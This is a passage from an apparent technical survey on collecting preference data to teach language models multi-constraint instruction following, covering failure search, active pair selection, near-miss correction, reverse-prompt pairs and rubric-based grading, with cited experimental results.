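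*Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) checked detectors of user dissatisfaction against users' own reports. Users were dissatisfied in 17.8% of cases, so the same share of random flags would be correct. Averaged over all detector settings, the best detectors for English raised the share of correct flags by up to 15 points, to about 33%, so most flags would still be false. Comparing a message with the same user's previous one may help, since a change in how someone writes can signal annoyance.

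Complaints also give a skewed picture of failures. Shi and colleagues report that users are twice as likely to comment when they are dissatisfied as when they are satisfied. For multi-constraint tasks, failures that users never notice are probably a bigger problem. If the school secretary's message runs to 66 words instead of 60, the secretary may send it without noticing. And a user who asks the model to "make it shorter" may be changing the request rather than pointing out a broken constraint.

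Complaints are useful because they come from real requests and may contain information that a model cannot supply. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares the revisions a model makes when given the user's feedback with those it makes from the conversation alone. It concludes that models cannot recover what the feedback adds.

### Letting reward models choose the pairs

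A developer often has more candidate pairs of responses than annotators can label. In active selection, a program chooses which pairs the annotators label. A common rule is to pick the pair on which several reward models disagree most. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) defines this as the pair whose predicted label varies most across the models. If a share p of the models scores the first response higher, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0 when they all agree and 0.25 when they split evenly.

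Suppose five reward models score three pairs of responses to the secretary's request. In each pair, the first response meets all the constraints.

| Fault in the second response | Lead of the first response, in each reward model | p | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs to 95 words and gives the reason | +3, +4, +3, +4, +3 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Runs to 66 words | +2, +1, +2, +1, −1 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Warm and well phrased, but gives the wrong reply address | +1, −1, +1, −1, +1 | 0.6 | 0.24 |

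The rule sends the third pair to an annotator, which is a good choice because the second response is a near miss, meaning a coherent response that meets most of the constraints but breaks at least one. If all five reward models had preferred the warm message with the wrong address, however, p and the variance would both be 0, and no annotator would see the pair. The rule finds cases where the reward models disagree, but it misses errors that they share. Reward models trained on the same data are likely to share some biases, and those biases cause many edge-case failures.

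A simpler rule in *CoAct* (2026) selects the pairs whose predicted preference is least certain. Like the previous rule, it skips pairs on which the prediction is confident but wrong.

Recent comparisons give little reason to prefer uncertain pairs. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested several rules for picking pairs. For each prompt, 30 models wrote responses, each rule picked two of them, and an LLM judge labelled the pair. They then trained one model with DPO on each rule's dataset. The table shows the gains in points, averaged over four benchmarks and separately for the one that tests whether a model follows checkable instructions.

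| Which two responses the rule picks | Average gain | Gain on checkable instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Two at random | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| The most uncertain pair | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| The largest plausible gap in quality | 12.0 | 2.5 |
| A large gap, with some randomness | 12.7 | 5.0 |

Picking the most uncertain pairs worked worse than picking at random, while picking pairs with a large gap between the two answers worked much better. Between 5,000 and 10,000 large-gap pairs worked better than 60,000 random ones. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that large-gap pairs give a clearer signal than pairs of similar answers.

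That advantage mostly disappears on the benchmark of checkable instructions, which is the closest to multi-constraint tasks. One of the large-gap rules did no better there than random choice, and the other did only about two points better. Selecting for large gaps also tends to exclude near misses. These rules choose responses for a given prompt, so they don't identify which prompts make a model fail.

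*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that first selected the prompts on which the model's responses were least predictable, then the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. Compared with random selection, the rule did not consistently increase how often judges preferred the trained model, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It did prevent some training runs of one small model, Gemma-2B, from collapsing.

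The two results may differ because Oh and colleagues compared responses from a single model, which leaves less room for large gaps than a pool of 30 models does. They tested only one selection rule, on models of up to 7 billion parameters.

Both teams used automated judges to label the pairs. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) instead used Anthropic's HH dataset, in which people chose the preferred responses. It reports that reward models trained on pairs selected by its rule picked the best of eight responses more accurately than those trained on random pairs. However, two other reward models judged which responses were best.

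### Sorting test results by skill

Developers can also group test questions by the skill they require and collect more data on the skills where the model scores lowest. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) automated this in *EvalTree*. On a mathematics benchmark, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of questions about combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% of those that applied trigonometry to geometry, a difference that an overall score would not show.

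EvalTree works in four steps:

1. A language model describes the skill that each question requires.
2. A program groups similar descriptions, then splits each group into smaller ones, which produces a tree that runs from broad skills to narrow ones.
3. A language model names each branch of the tree.
4. A statistical test checks whether the score on a branch is below a chosen threshold by more than chance would explain.

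The method reports a branch as a weakness only if all its sufficiently large sub-branches also fail the test. Otherwise it searches further down, so that it doesn't report a problem with abstract algebra as a weakness in algebra generally.

The test can miss rare edge cases, even ones the model always fails, because it needs enough questions to detect a weakness. Suppose the threshold is 60% and the model gets 8 of 20 questions right. A model with a true accuracy of 60% would do that badly or worse 5.7% of the time, which is just above the usual 5% cutoff. With 16 right out of 40, the figure is 0.8%, and the branch counts as weak. But if a skill appears in only three questions and the model fails all of them, the figure is 0.4³, or 6.4%, so the skill does not count as a weakness.

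Zeng and colleagues then had a language model write new training examples for the weak skills. Training on these examples improved Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the mathematics benchmark 2.5 times as much as training on the same amount of general mathematics data. The examples were meant to be imitated, so the result shows that choosing the right topics helps, but it does not test preference pairs.

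*Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training* (2025) uses a stronger model to identify the skills a weaker model lacks, based on its wrong answers. These are often basic skills, such as algebraic computation. The researchers then build training data around them.

For multi-constraint tasks, sorting whole prompts is too coarse, because a prompt with eight constraints may fail on only one. *CRAFT* (2026) therefore sorts individual rubric criteria instead of prompts. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) keeps the task as the unit but infers which skill is missing. It borrows a model from educational testing:

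probability of success = (1 − s)^η × g^(1 − η)

Here η is 1 if the model being tested has mastered every skill the task requires, and 0 if it lacks any of them. The model fails with probability s when it has all the skills, and succeeds with probability g when it lacks one or more. With s = 0.1 and g = 0.2, it succeeds 90% of the time in the first case and 20% in the second. If the model usually passes tasks that specify a word limit and a tone, but fails when they also specify who should receive replies, it probably has trouble following the reply instruction.

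A low score can also reflect a problem with the grading. Zeng and colleagues applied EvalTree to Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, and found that GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models on a group of prompts about sensitive communication. Many of these prompts were toxic requests, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused. Training GPT-4 on more such votes would have taught it to comply with toxic requests.

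### Which prompts to throw away

Some failures come from faulty prompts, which no response could satisfy or which reasonable people interpret differently. Searching for failures raises the share of such prompts in the data. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 prompts are faulty and always produce a failure, and that the model fails on 5% of the other 980. Faulty prompts then account for 20 of the 69 failures, or 29%. If the model improves until it fails on only 1% of the other prompts, that share rises to 67%, so checking prompts matters more as models get better.

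Many collected prompts are faulty. A human reviewer for *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (2026), a benchmark of instructions for models that handle images, rejected 287 of 589 borderline items. In *Beat the AI*, three other people tried to answer each question in the test sets. All three failed to match the original answer on 12% of the questions that the weakest model had answered wrongly, and on 17% of those that the strongest had answered wrongly.

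The surest way to show that a request is possible is to write a response that meets all its constraints. A strong model can try to do this, as in COMPLEXIF, but this approach discards possible requests that no current model can fulfill. A person can write the response instead, which avoids that problem but costs more.

Two people can detect ambiguity in a prompt by separately writing down what a correct response must do before they see the model's attempt. If they disagree, they can reword the prompt. *AdversaBench* likewise fixes the expected behaviour in advance and specifies "exactly 3 sentences" instead of "a brief summary". But one of its prompts asks for both a three-sentence summary and a detailed explanation. The benchmark counts a response as a failure for breaking the length limit, though a reader might think the limit applied only to the summary.

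Collectors should keep a prompt that lacks information if the right response is to ask a question, as with the undefined "Initial Exhibition Date" on the film form, and the annotator knows this. The danger is grading such a prompt as if it had an answer. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) shows that rubrics written by language models can reward wrong answers to unanswerable prompts.

Strict checks also remove some valid prompts. *Beat the AI* acknowledges that its filter discarded some good questions, and its checkers did worse on harder questions. When a prompt fails a check, another reader can decide whether the prompt or the checker was at fault.

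### Why found failures do not give a failure rate

How many failures collectors find depends on how they search. In *Models in the Loop*, the same model's error rate ranged from 0.6% to 9.5% depending on how annotators wrote the questions. Sparrow's 8% rate of rule-breaking was measured under deliberate attack, so it is weak evidence of how often Sparrow would break a rule in normal use.

The mix of failures can mislead as well. The overall failure rate in ordinary use is the sum, over all types of request, of

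share of requests × failure rate for that type

Suppose 2% of real requests set a word limit and the model fails 30% of them, while 20% specify who should receive replies and the model fails 5% of those. If no request does both, word-limit failures make up 0.6% of all requests and reply-instruction failures make up 1.0%. A collector who writes equal numbers of both types will find six times as many word-limit failures, even though reply-instruction failures are more common in real use.

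To estimate how often a model fails, a developer has to grade every response to a random sample of ordinary requests. If the model fails on 10 of 1,000 such requests, its true failure rate is probably between about 0.5% and 1.8%. Ten failures are far too few to train on, so the developer also has to search for failures.

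## How should a pair of responses be built so that it teaches the missed requirement?

A model can learn from any difference between two responses, so a collector who wants to correct one missed constraint has to build the pair so that little besides that constraint could explain the preference label.

Suppose the school secretary's request now has four constraints. The message cancelling Thursday's trip must stay under 60 words, leave out the reason, give the new date of 14 May, and direct replies to the school office. The model writes this near miss, which has 53 words and breaks only the last constraint:

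> Dear parents, we're so sorry, but Thursday's trip won't be going ahead. We've already found a new date, 14 May, and the children have plenty to look forward to! If you have any questions, please reply to your child's class teacher.

A collector could pair it with a short correct message:

> Thursday's trip is cancelled. The new date is 14 May. Please send any replies to the school office.

Or the collector could keep the near miss and change only its ending, to "please just reply to the school office".

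In the first pair, the label fits the rule "send replies to the office", but it fits "be brief", "don't apologise" and "avoid exclamation marks" equally well. If the short message wins in many such pairs, the model may learn to be brief but learn little about reply addresses.

The edited pair rules out those explanations. A language model's log-probability for a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words, each given the prompt and the words before it. The first 49 words are the same in both messages, so their terms cancel in the DPO loss, which then depends only on how probable each ending is.

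Even this pair could still teach the model that "the school office" is always the better ending, which is wrong because another request might require replies to go to the teacher. The model also needs examples in which the request changes, so that it learns that the right ending depends on the request.

### What loosely matched pairs teach

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied how preference data teach five surface features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they used a language model to rewrite responses to 100 queries so that one version had much more of the feature and the rest stayed roughly the same. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority choice with the choices of four reward models.

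The reward models' rankings differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs on average, and on more than half the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. The models scored the version with a list higher 89.5% of the time, but people chose it nearly as often, so disagreement on those pairs was low.

The training data partly explain these habits. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one response used a list, that response was labelled as preferred 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Bharadwaj and colleagues treat these labels as human choices, although the collection pools many datasets. Even a small imbalance can matter, because jargon is easier for a reward model to detect than correctness.

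To repair the reward models, the researchers took training pairs in which neither response had a given feature, used GPT-4o to add the feature to the rejected response, and kept the label the same. Further training on these pairs lowered average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length.

Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this overcorrection, because the reward models had not favoured either feature more than people did. The added pairs always put the feature in the rejected response, which teaches that it is bad. To teach that a feature is irrelevant, a collector would need it to appear about equally often in chosen and rejected responses. The secretary's chosen and rejected messages should therefore each include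 some warm ones and some curt ones.

### Correcting a near miss

The edited message above is an example of near-miss correction, which works as follows:

1. Sample responses from the model being trained and check each constraint separately.
2. Keep a response that meets most of the constraints but not all.
3. Change only what the broken constraint requires.
4. Check every constraint again, because a correction can break another one.
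5. Label the corrected response as chosen and the original as rejected.

Methods differ mainly in who makes the correction. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe several in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*. In From Complex to Simple, a stronger model corrects the trained model's response. In SPaR, the model searches through its own step-by-step revisions. BMC changes the failed response as little as possible.

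Small models have difficulty correcting their own work. *MuSC* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a method in which Llama 3 8B revised its own responses to build pairs. Training on these pairs lowered the model's score on one test of complex instructions from 61.5 to 55.9. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model was unable to correct itself on such instructions.

Having a stronger model write the correction creates a different problem, because the chosen response may then differ from the rejected one in style throughout. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme version of this in *AIR*, a study of what makes preference data effective. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on pairs that each contained one of its own responses and one from another model. When either could be the chosen response, the model averaged 29.4 over three benchmarks. The average was 23.4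 when the chosen response was always its own, and 15.9 when it always came from another model, slightly below the model's 16.9 before preference training.

He et al. suspect that the model learned to tell the two sources apart instead of learning what made a response good. A light edit carries less of this risk than a full rewrite because it keeps most of the trained model's words. A stronger model can also explain what went wrong and let the trained model rewrite the response.

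### Changing the prompt

Another way to create a contrast is to change the constraints in the prompt. Huang and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. A model splits the prompt into separate constraints.
2. A program removes some of them at random.
3. The model writes two prompts, one with all the constraints and one with the reduced set.
4. It answers both. The answer to the full prompt becomes the chosen response, and the answer to the reduced prompt becomes the rejected one.

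If the step removes the reply instruction from the secretary's request, the model may well write "reply to the class teacher" by default. Both responses come from the same model and similar prompts, so they should differ less in style than responses from two models. Training uses the full prompt for both.

The four steps include no check that the responses differ on the removed constraint. Suppose the model directs replies to the office 95% of the time when told to and 40% of the time otherwise. Then 57% of pairs will show the intended contrast, 2% will show the reverse, and the other 41% will show no difference.

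The method still worked better than sampling two responses to the same prompt. On one benchmark, Llama 3 8B met every constraint on 24% of tasks before training and 32% after it. Training on pairs of ordinary samples gave 26% when the model judged the pairs itself and 25% when GPT-4 judged them, so better labels did not make up for a weak contrast between the responses. Part of the gain may come from the method's other component, which weights words in the loss depending on how certain the model is about them under each prompt. GPT-4o graded all these results.

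*IOPO*, by Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), uses two prompts that differ slightly in their constraints, x₁ and x₂, with a fitting response to each, y₁ and y₂. Training favours the two matched combinations over the two mismatched ones. In the notation of the DPO loss, the terms simplify to:

IOPO loss = −log σ(s(x₁, y₁) + s(x₂, y₂) − s(x₁, y₂) − s(x₂, y₁))

In this formula, a general preference for one style cancels out. Suppose y₁ is the warmer message and the model learns to give warm messages 2 extra points whatever the prompt. That adds 2 to both s(x₁, y₁) and s(x₂, y₁), but the formula gives these terms opposite signs, so the loss stays the same. The model can lower the loss only by learning which response fits which prompt.

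Zhang and colleagues report an average improvement of 2.5% over ordinary DPO on their tests. A language model produced their 119,345 training prompts, which average 4.4 constraints each, while people checked the 1,042 test prompts.

When both responses in a pair break a constraint, *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) proposes changing the prompt to reverse the constraint that one of them breaks. Suppose one message directs replies to the office but runs to 66 words, and the other is the 53-word near miss that names the teacher. Each meets three of the four constraints, so neither is clearly better. If the prompt instead requires more than 60 words, the 66-word message meets all four constraints and the near miss breaks two. If the prompt instead directs replies to the teacher, the near miss meets all four and the longer message breaks two. This turns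 one ambiguous comparison into two clear ones, and no one has to find a perfect response to the original prompt. Models made and judged all the pairs in that work.

Li and colleagues argue that opposites are too narrow a set of changes. Their method, cross-relational preference learning, covers three relationships between the responses that two prompts allow. For a limit of under 60 words, they could be:

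| Relationship | Changed limit | Lengths that satisfy both limits |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Under 80 words | Under 60 |
| Partial overlap | 40 to 80 words | 40 to 59 |
| No overlap | 60 words or more | None |

In the partial-overlap case, a 30-word message is better than a 70-word one under the original limit and worse under the new one. A 50-word message is correct under both. Such pairs can teach a model where a limit lies and that a changed prompt does not always require a different response. A language model writes a separate program to check each constraint, and each program must get at least five of six test cases right.

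The method raised Qwen2.5 7B's task pass rate on IFEval, a common test of program-checked constraints, from 71.2% to 90.7% after training on 12,000 pairs built from other IFEval prompts. On IFBench, which uses less familiar constraints, the rate rose only from 26.5% to 32.0%, about the same as the 31.3% from AutoIF, an older method that also checks responses with programs. On a test that includes constraints a program cannot check, it rose from 50.9% to 55.4%, compared with 52.5% for AutoIF. The advantage is clearest on constraints like those used in training.

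### Bidirectional Preference Synthesis

In *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) combine near-miss correction with a second prompt. The usual correction gives what they call a forward pair, in which the corrected response is better than the failed one under the original prompt. The reverse pair uses the same two responses under a new prompt that the failed response satisfies, so the failed response becomes the preferred one.

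The trained model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small model with 4 billion parameters, and the teacher was Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model. The small model first wrote three responses to each of 2,000 prompts whose constraints a program can check.

**Filtering by pass ratio.** The pass ratio r is the fraction of a prompt's constraints that a response meets. The secretary's near miss has r = 3/4. A response with r = 1 needs no correction, and one with r = 0 is unlikely to fit any similar request. Of the 6,000 responses, 3,420 fell between these extremes, including 2,428 with r of at least 0.5.

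The teacher listed the broken constraints, the changes needed and the facts worth keeping, but did not write a replacement. The small model used this hint to revise its own response. Wang and colleagues kept only the revisions that met every constraint, which left 1,443 forward pairs.

The teacher summarised what each failed response had achieved and excluded responses that were false, unsafe, incoherent or incomplete. It then wrote a second prompt that the failed response would satisfy. This prompt had to state what the response did, rather than just delete the broken constraint, and it could not quote the response or ask for a copy of it. For the secretary's near miss, the new prompt would ask for a message that directs replies to the class teacher.

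The teacher validated each reverse pair in a separate step, checking that the second prompt read like an independent request, that the failed response fully satisfied it, and that the corrected response was clearly a worse answer to it. Of 316 candidates, 282 passed. Adding these to the forward pairs gave a dataset of 1,725 pairs for ordinary DPO.

One of the harder examples started with a request to name the country with the world's largest clock, in Ukrainian and with several rules about particular words. The small model described the world's largest country, Russia, instead. The corrected answer about the clock is preferred under the original prompt, while the answer about Russia is preferred under a second prompt about the largest country by area. Only 8 of the 282 reverse pairs involved such mistakes about content, while 153 involved format or structure.

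Wang and colleagues tested the effect on 146 other pairs of responses, each with an original and a second prompt. They compared the result with training on the forward pairs alone.

| Training data | Correct ranking, original prompt | Correct ranking, second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pairs only | 99.3% | 6.8% |
| Forward pairs, with 282 duplicated | 99.3% | 6.8% |
| Forward pairs plus 282 with mechanically reversed constraints | 95.9% | 32.9% |
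| Forward pairs plus the 282 reverse pairs | 100.0% | 62.3% |

The duplicates show that the larger number of pairs does not explain the improvement. Mechanical reversal, which edits the broken constraint in the original prompt without considering what the response achieved as a whole, helped about half as much. Results were similar on 151 pairs that a different teacher, Kimi K2.6, built and checked: 9.3% with forward pairs only and 61.6% with reverse pairs added.

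These rankings use DPO's implicit reward, so the 6.8% means that forward-only training nearly always shifted the model towards the corrected response, even where the failed response was right. It does not mean the model would write the wrong response 93% of the time. Adding the reverse pairs brought the average shift under the second prompt close to zero, so they mostly prevented the unwanted change without creating a strong preference the other way.

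The next table shows average scores on IFBench, IFEval and Multi-IF, a test of conversations with three turns in eight languages.

| Training data | IFBench | IFEval | Multi-IF, first turn | Multi-IF, third turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 33.6 | 87.2 | 85.7 | 69.5 |
| Forward pairs only | 34.4 | 87.4 | 87.2 | 66.1 |
| With mechanically reversed constraints | 32.6 | 88.6 | 86.9 | 69.3 |
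| With second prompts shuffled between pairs | 33.2 | 88.3 | 87.6 | 68.3 |
| With the 282 reverse pairs | 35.5 | 90.3 | 87.9 | 70.5 |

Adding the reverse pairs helped most clearly in the third turn. Forward-only training lowered the score by 3.3 points from the starting model, while training with the reverse pairs included raised it by 1.0. Forward-only training also increased the average length of an IFBench response from 1,584 to 5,920 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 2,565 with the reverse pairs. Writing longer responses may be a crude way to satisfy more constraints.

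The evidence for better results on single requests is weaker. Training with reverse pairs beat forward-only training on IFEval by 2.9 points in the table, but by an average of 1.0 point over three training runs. On IFBench, an earlier checkpoint of the forward-only model scored 36.2, compared with 35.5 for the model trained with reverse pairs, though that checkpoint scored 2.6 points lower than the reverse-pair model on Multi-IF overall. Raising the number of reverse pairs from about 20% to 30% of the number of forward pairs lowered the IFBench score to 32.8.

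A separate experiment on tool use tested what the model writes as well as how it ranks responses. In each case, one argument of a tool call was wrong for the original request but right for a similar request. Compared with forward-only training, adding reverse pairs raised the share of correct rankings under the similar request from 75.9% to 82.4%. It also raised how often the model produced the correct call for both requests, from 44.3% to 48.9%. Both gains are much smaller than the rise in correct rankings from 6.8% to 62.3% in the main experiment.

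### How different should the two responses be?

Minimal pairs make the cause of a label clear, but Xie and colleagues found that they tend to produce weak updates. Two studies tested how large the gap in quality between the two responses should be.

In *AIR*, He and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B score each response from 0 to 9 and grouped pairs by the difference in score. Training on pairs with a gap of 2 or 3 gave the best average benchmark result, 1.3 points above pairs with a gap of 1 and 5.4 points above pairs with a gap of 4 or more. He and colleagues think small gaps give unreliable labels and large ones make the comparison too easy.

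Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following*, measured the gap between the two responses in a pair by the share of constraints each one met. A model wrote 48,000 prompts with four to six constraints each, and a program computed the shares. Pairs with a large gap worked better than pairs with a small one, and a mixture often worked best.

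Both studies found that pairs with small gaps worked less well, but their results differ for large gaps, perhaps partly because the two scales measure different things. In Kim and colleagues' study, a response that breaks four of five constraints creates a large gap, even though it may be fluent and informative enough to earn a fairly high overall score. In *AIR*, a large gap means that one response is much worse in general. Unreliable labels cannot fully explain why small gaps did worse, because Kim and colleagues' labels came from a program. A response that breaks four constraints may teach more than one that breaks a single constraint.

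Two responses can share much of their wording and still differ in quality. The two versions of the secretary's message have 49 words in common, but only one is right. Kim and colleagues tested the effect of shared wording with a search that branches partway through a response, which produces pairs with the same beginning. Training on these pairs gave small but consistent gains over training on independently written pairs, and the results varied less between training set-ups.

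The two studies' findings about whether the chosen response has to be good can both be true, although they also seem to disagree here. He and colleagues found that, with the gap held about constant, pairs whose chosen response scored 8 or 9 did 9.4 points better than pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less. Kim and colleagues found that the gap mattered more than how correct the responses were. The quality of the chosen response can matter a lot and still matter less than the gap. For correcting a missed constraint, a fully correct chosen response is safer, because one that breaks a different constraint may teach that mistake.

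A collector could combine pairs whose responses differ on several constraints with near misses that differ on only one, keeping the wording of the two responses similar in both kinds of pair. A model would probably learn too slowly from near misses alone. If every pair differed on several constraints, the data would seldom show the model its most common mistake, which is breaking a single constraint in an otherwise good response.

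### How hard should the prompts be?

Kim and colleagues found that models trained on moderately difficult prompts generalised better, even to more complex tasks. With very hard prompts, the model seldom produces a correct response to use as the chosen one. If it meets every constraint 2% of the time, eight independent attempts include a success for only 15% of prompts, compared with 94% if it meets them 30% of the time. Hard prompts also trained the model less well when the number of pairs was the same.

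He et al. selected prompts by how much scores varied between responses from different models. Prompts with low variation worked better than those with high variation, by 4.6 points on one benchmark and 3.7 on another. Their explanation is that low-variation prompts require the model to learn subtle distinctions instead of obvious errors. Low variation can also mean that every model does equally badly, so these prompts are not necessarily easy.

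A prompt can also be hard because it is unclear. *Instruction Quality Matters* (Lee, Lee and Chang, 2026) found that unclear prompts lowered the quality of both the best and the worst responses that a model produced. The resulting pairs often contrast a mediocre response with an obviously bad one. The model soon ranks these pairs correctly and stops learning from them. In the study, GPT-4o rewrote the weak prompts before the model answered them. After DPO on the new pairs, Llama 3 8B won 18.8% of length-adjusted comparisons on a general test, compared with 11.9% after DPO on pairs from the original prompts. Mistral 7B improved less, from 13.0% to 14.6%.

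Rewriting prompts is risky for edge cases. Human reviewers judged that 88.4% of the rewritten prompts kept the core task, so about one in nine did not. A clearer prompt may also remove the difficulty that the collector wanted the model to learn to handle. If GPT-4o added a definition of "Initial Exhibition Date" to the film form, the model being trained would no longer need to notice that it was missing.

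### What people contributed

Models wrote the responses in all of these constructions, and a model or a program also decided the labels in nearly all of them. People mostly checked the results. In Wang and colleagues' study, three annotators judged each of 200 test cases without knowing the intended answer. The majority agreed with the reversed label in 99% of cases and found 91% of the second prompts natural. Only 83% of cases passed every check, including whether the failed response fully satisfied the new prompt. The pass rate was 99% for cases built with Gemini and 67% for those built with Kimi.

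In *LearnLM* (2024), a paper on adapting Google's Gemini models for teaching, each conversation started with a different instruction about how the tutor should behave, and human raters labelled the model's responses by how closely they followed it. Reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on these labels improved instruction following much more than imitating example conversations did. The paper's explanation is that preference judgments often capture subtle differences in how a model interprets an instruction over a long conversation.

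People are most useful for constraints that a program cannot check, such as whether a message hints at the reason for a cancellation. An annotator could correct a response that narrowly fails such a constraint by changing as few words as possible, then write the request that the original response would have satisfied. This would take longer than choosing between two responses, and none of these studies tested whether pairs made this way train a model better than machine-made pairs.

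## When do written criteria work better than a single overall choice?

When a request has 20 constraints, a single choice between two responses loses most of what the annotator noticed. Suppose the first response breaks constraints 4 and 11, the second breaks 7, 11 and 16, and the annotator picks the first. Training on that pair teaches the model to meet constraints 7 and 16. But it pushes the model towards breaking constraint 4, because only the chosen response broke it, and teaches nothing about constraint 11, because both responses broke it.

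A rubric replaces a single overall choice with 20 yes-or-no questions, and the answers show every requirement a response missed. An LLM judge can then use the same rubric to grade thousands of new responses during training.

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, compared overall scores with separate scores for each criterion. They had Qwen2.5 7B write two responses to each of 130,000 real user requests. They labelled the pairs in several ways and used DPO to train a copy of the model on each set of labels. The table shows how often the trained models met every constraint on one test and how often, after correcting for length, a judge preferred their answers to reference answers on a test of general requests.

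| Source of the labels | Every constraint met | Preferred on general requests |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.4% | 36.2% |
| Overall score from a reward model | 69.5% | 41.5% |
| Overall score from an LLM judge | 70.3% | 33.4% |
| Checklist written for each request | 75.3% | 37.1% |

The checklist worked best for constraints and the reward model for general requests. The same judge, Qwen2.5 72B, gave the overall scores in the third row and the checklist scores in the fourth, so the criteria probably made most of the difference. Programs checked some of the checklist items, but the model still reached 73.8% on constraints without the programs. Models wrote the checklists and supplied all the labels, so the comparison doesn't directly test human annotators.

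### Writing one rubric

*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes how experts write rubrics for Surge AI, a company that sells training data. Their method can be applied to the school secretary's message with its four constraints.

The rubric's author starts by reading several model responses and restating what the user wants and why. The secretary wants parents to know that the trip is postponed and when it will now happen, without learning the reason. The message therefore can't hint at the reason either, for example by wishing a teacher a quick recovery.

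A criterion that follows the literal wording of a request can reward a useless answer. Surge AI gives the example of a user who asks for the last three characters of each filename to get the file extension. Three characters are too few for ".jpeg" and too many for ".c", so a criterion that requires exactly three would reward code that fails on both.

Next, the author splits the intent into criteria. Mehta and colleagues stop splitting at the smallest unit that still means something, whereas the usual advice is that each criterion should test one thing. Suppose the author split the new date, 14 May, into three criteria: the message gives a date, the date is in May, and it is the 14th. A message that said 15 May would meet two of the three, even though parents would turn up on the wrong day. "Gives 14 May as the new date" should be one criterion. The date and the reply address should be separate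 criteria, because getting one right is useful even if the other is wrong.

The author then grades a reference response by hand and checks whether the LLM judge gives the same grade. If the grades differ, the criterion's wording may be ambiguous. For example, one criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge marked the phrase "his heart" as a violation. The author fixed this by specifying poetic alliteration, the repetition of stressed consonant sounds at the start of words.

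If the judge and the criterion's writer both pass one good response, that is weak evidence that the judge applies the criterion correctly, since a judge that passes everything would also agree. So the writer edits the response so that it should fail, and checks that the judge fails it. For example, the writer could change "please reply to the school office" to "please reply to the school office or your child's class teacher". If the judge still passes the message, the criterion should say "directs replies only to the school office".

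Someone who reads model responses before writing the criteria may write criteria that favour one of them, but also sees which mistakes models make. Viswanathan and colleagues had a model write checklists either from the request alone or after seeing responses of varying quality. A model trained on the request-only checklists met every constraint on 72.8% of tasks, compared with 75.3% for one trained on checklists written after seeing responses.

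### Do people need to write the criteria?

Expert rubrics are expensive, so developers often have a language model write them. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this affects a judge's ability to pick the better of two responses. It uses 1,147 difficult pairs, including many in which the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident. Each judge chose between the responses without a rubric, with a rubric it wrote itself, and with one that people wrote. The table shows how often three of the seven judges agreed with the human preference.

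| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

All seven judges were 22 to 28 points more accurate with human rubrics than with rubrics they wrote themselves. Adding more machine-written criteria did not close the gap, but Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% accuracy with only two randomly chosen human criteria per pair.

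In one pair, a user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric required the response to ask for the rate rather than calculate from a guess. The machine-written rubric missed this requirement and checked the arithmetic, so it favoured a response that assumed 3% over one that asked. The film form with the undefined "Initial Exhibition Date" would probably cause the same problem.

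Human rubrics did not prevent every error. In one case, the rubric required a real NFL quarterback and a screenplay format. The judge noticed that neither response named an NFL quarterback, but chose the one that met four of the five criteria instead of treating the quarterback requirement as essential.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, found a much smaller difference when they used rubrics for training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical conversations and scored it against physicians' criteria on other conversations. The model scored 34.8% after training with human rubrics and 35.9% with machine-written rubrics based on a reference answer. It scored 32.0% with machine-written rubrics made without the reference answer, and 23.9% with a single score from 1 to 10 instead of a rubric.

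The two results can both be true. Zhang and colleagues chose pairs that mislead judges and had models write the rubrics from the request alone. In the medical study, the reference answer supplied much of what an expert would have put in the rubric, and errors in individual rubrics may have averaged out over thousands of prompts. Human-written rubrics probably help most on edge cases, where a model writing the rubric is likely to miss the same detail as a model writing the response.

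### Partial credit or all-or-nothing?

To turn the verdicts into a reward, Mehta and colleagues divide the criteria into three groups and calculate

r = (share of required criteria met) + α × (share of bonus criteria met) − β × (share of penalty criteria broken)

Here α and β are nonnegative weights on the last two groups, and an empty group counts as zero. In the main experiment on following instructions, every criterion was required, so the reward was the share of criteria met.

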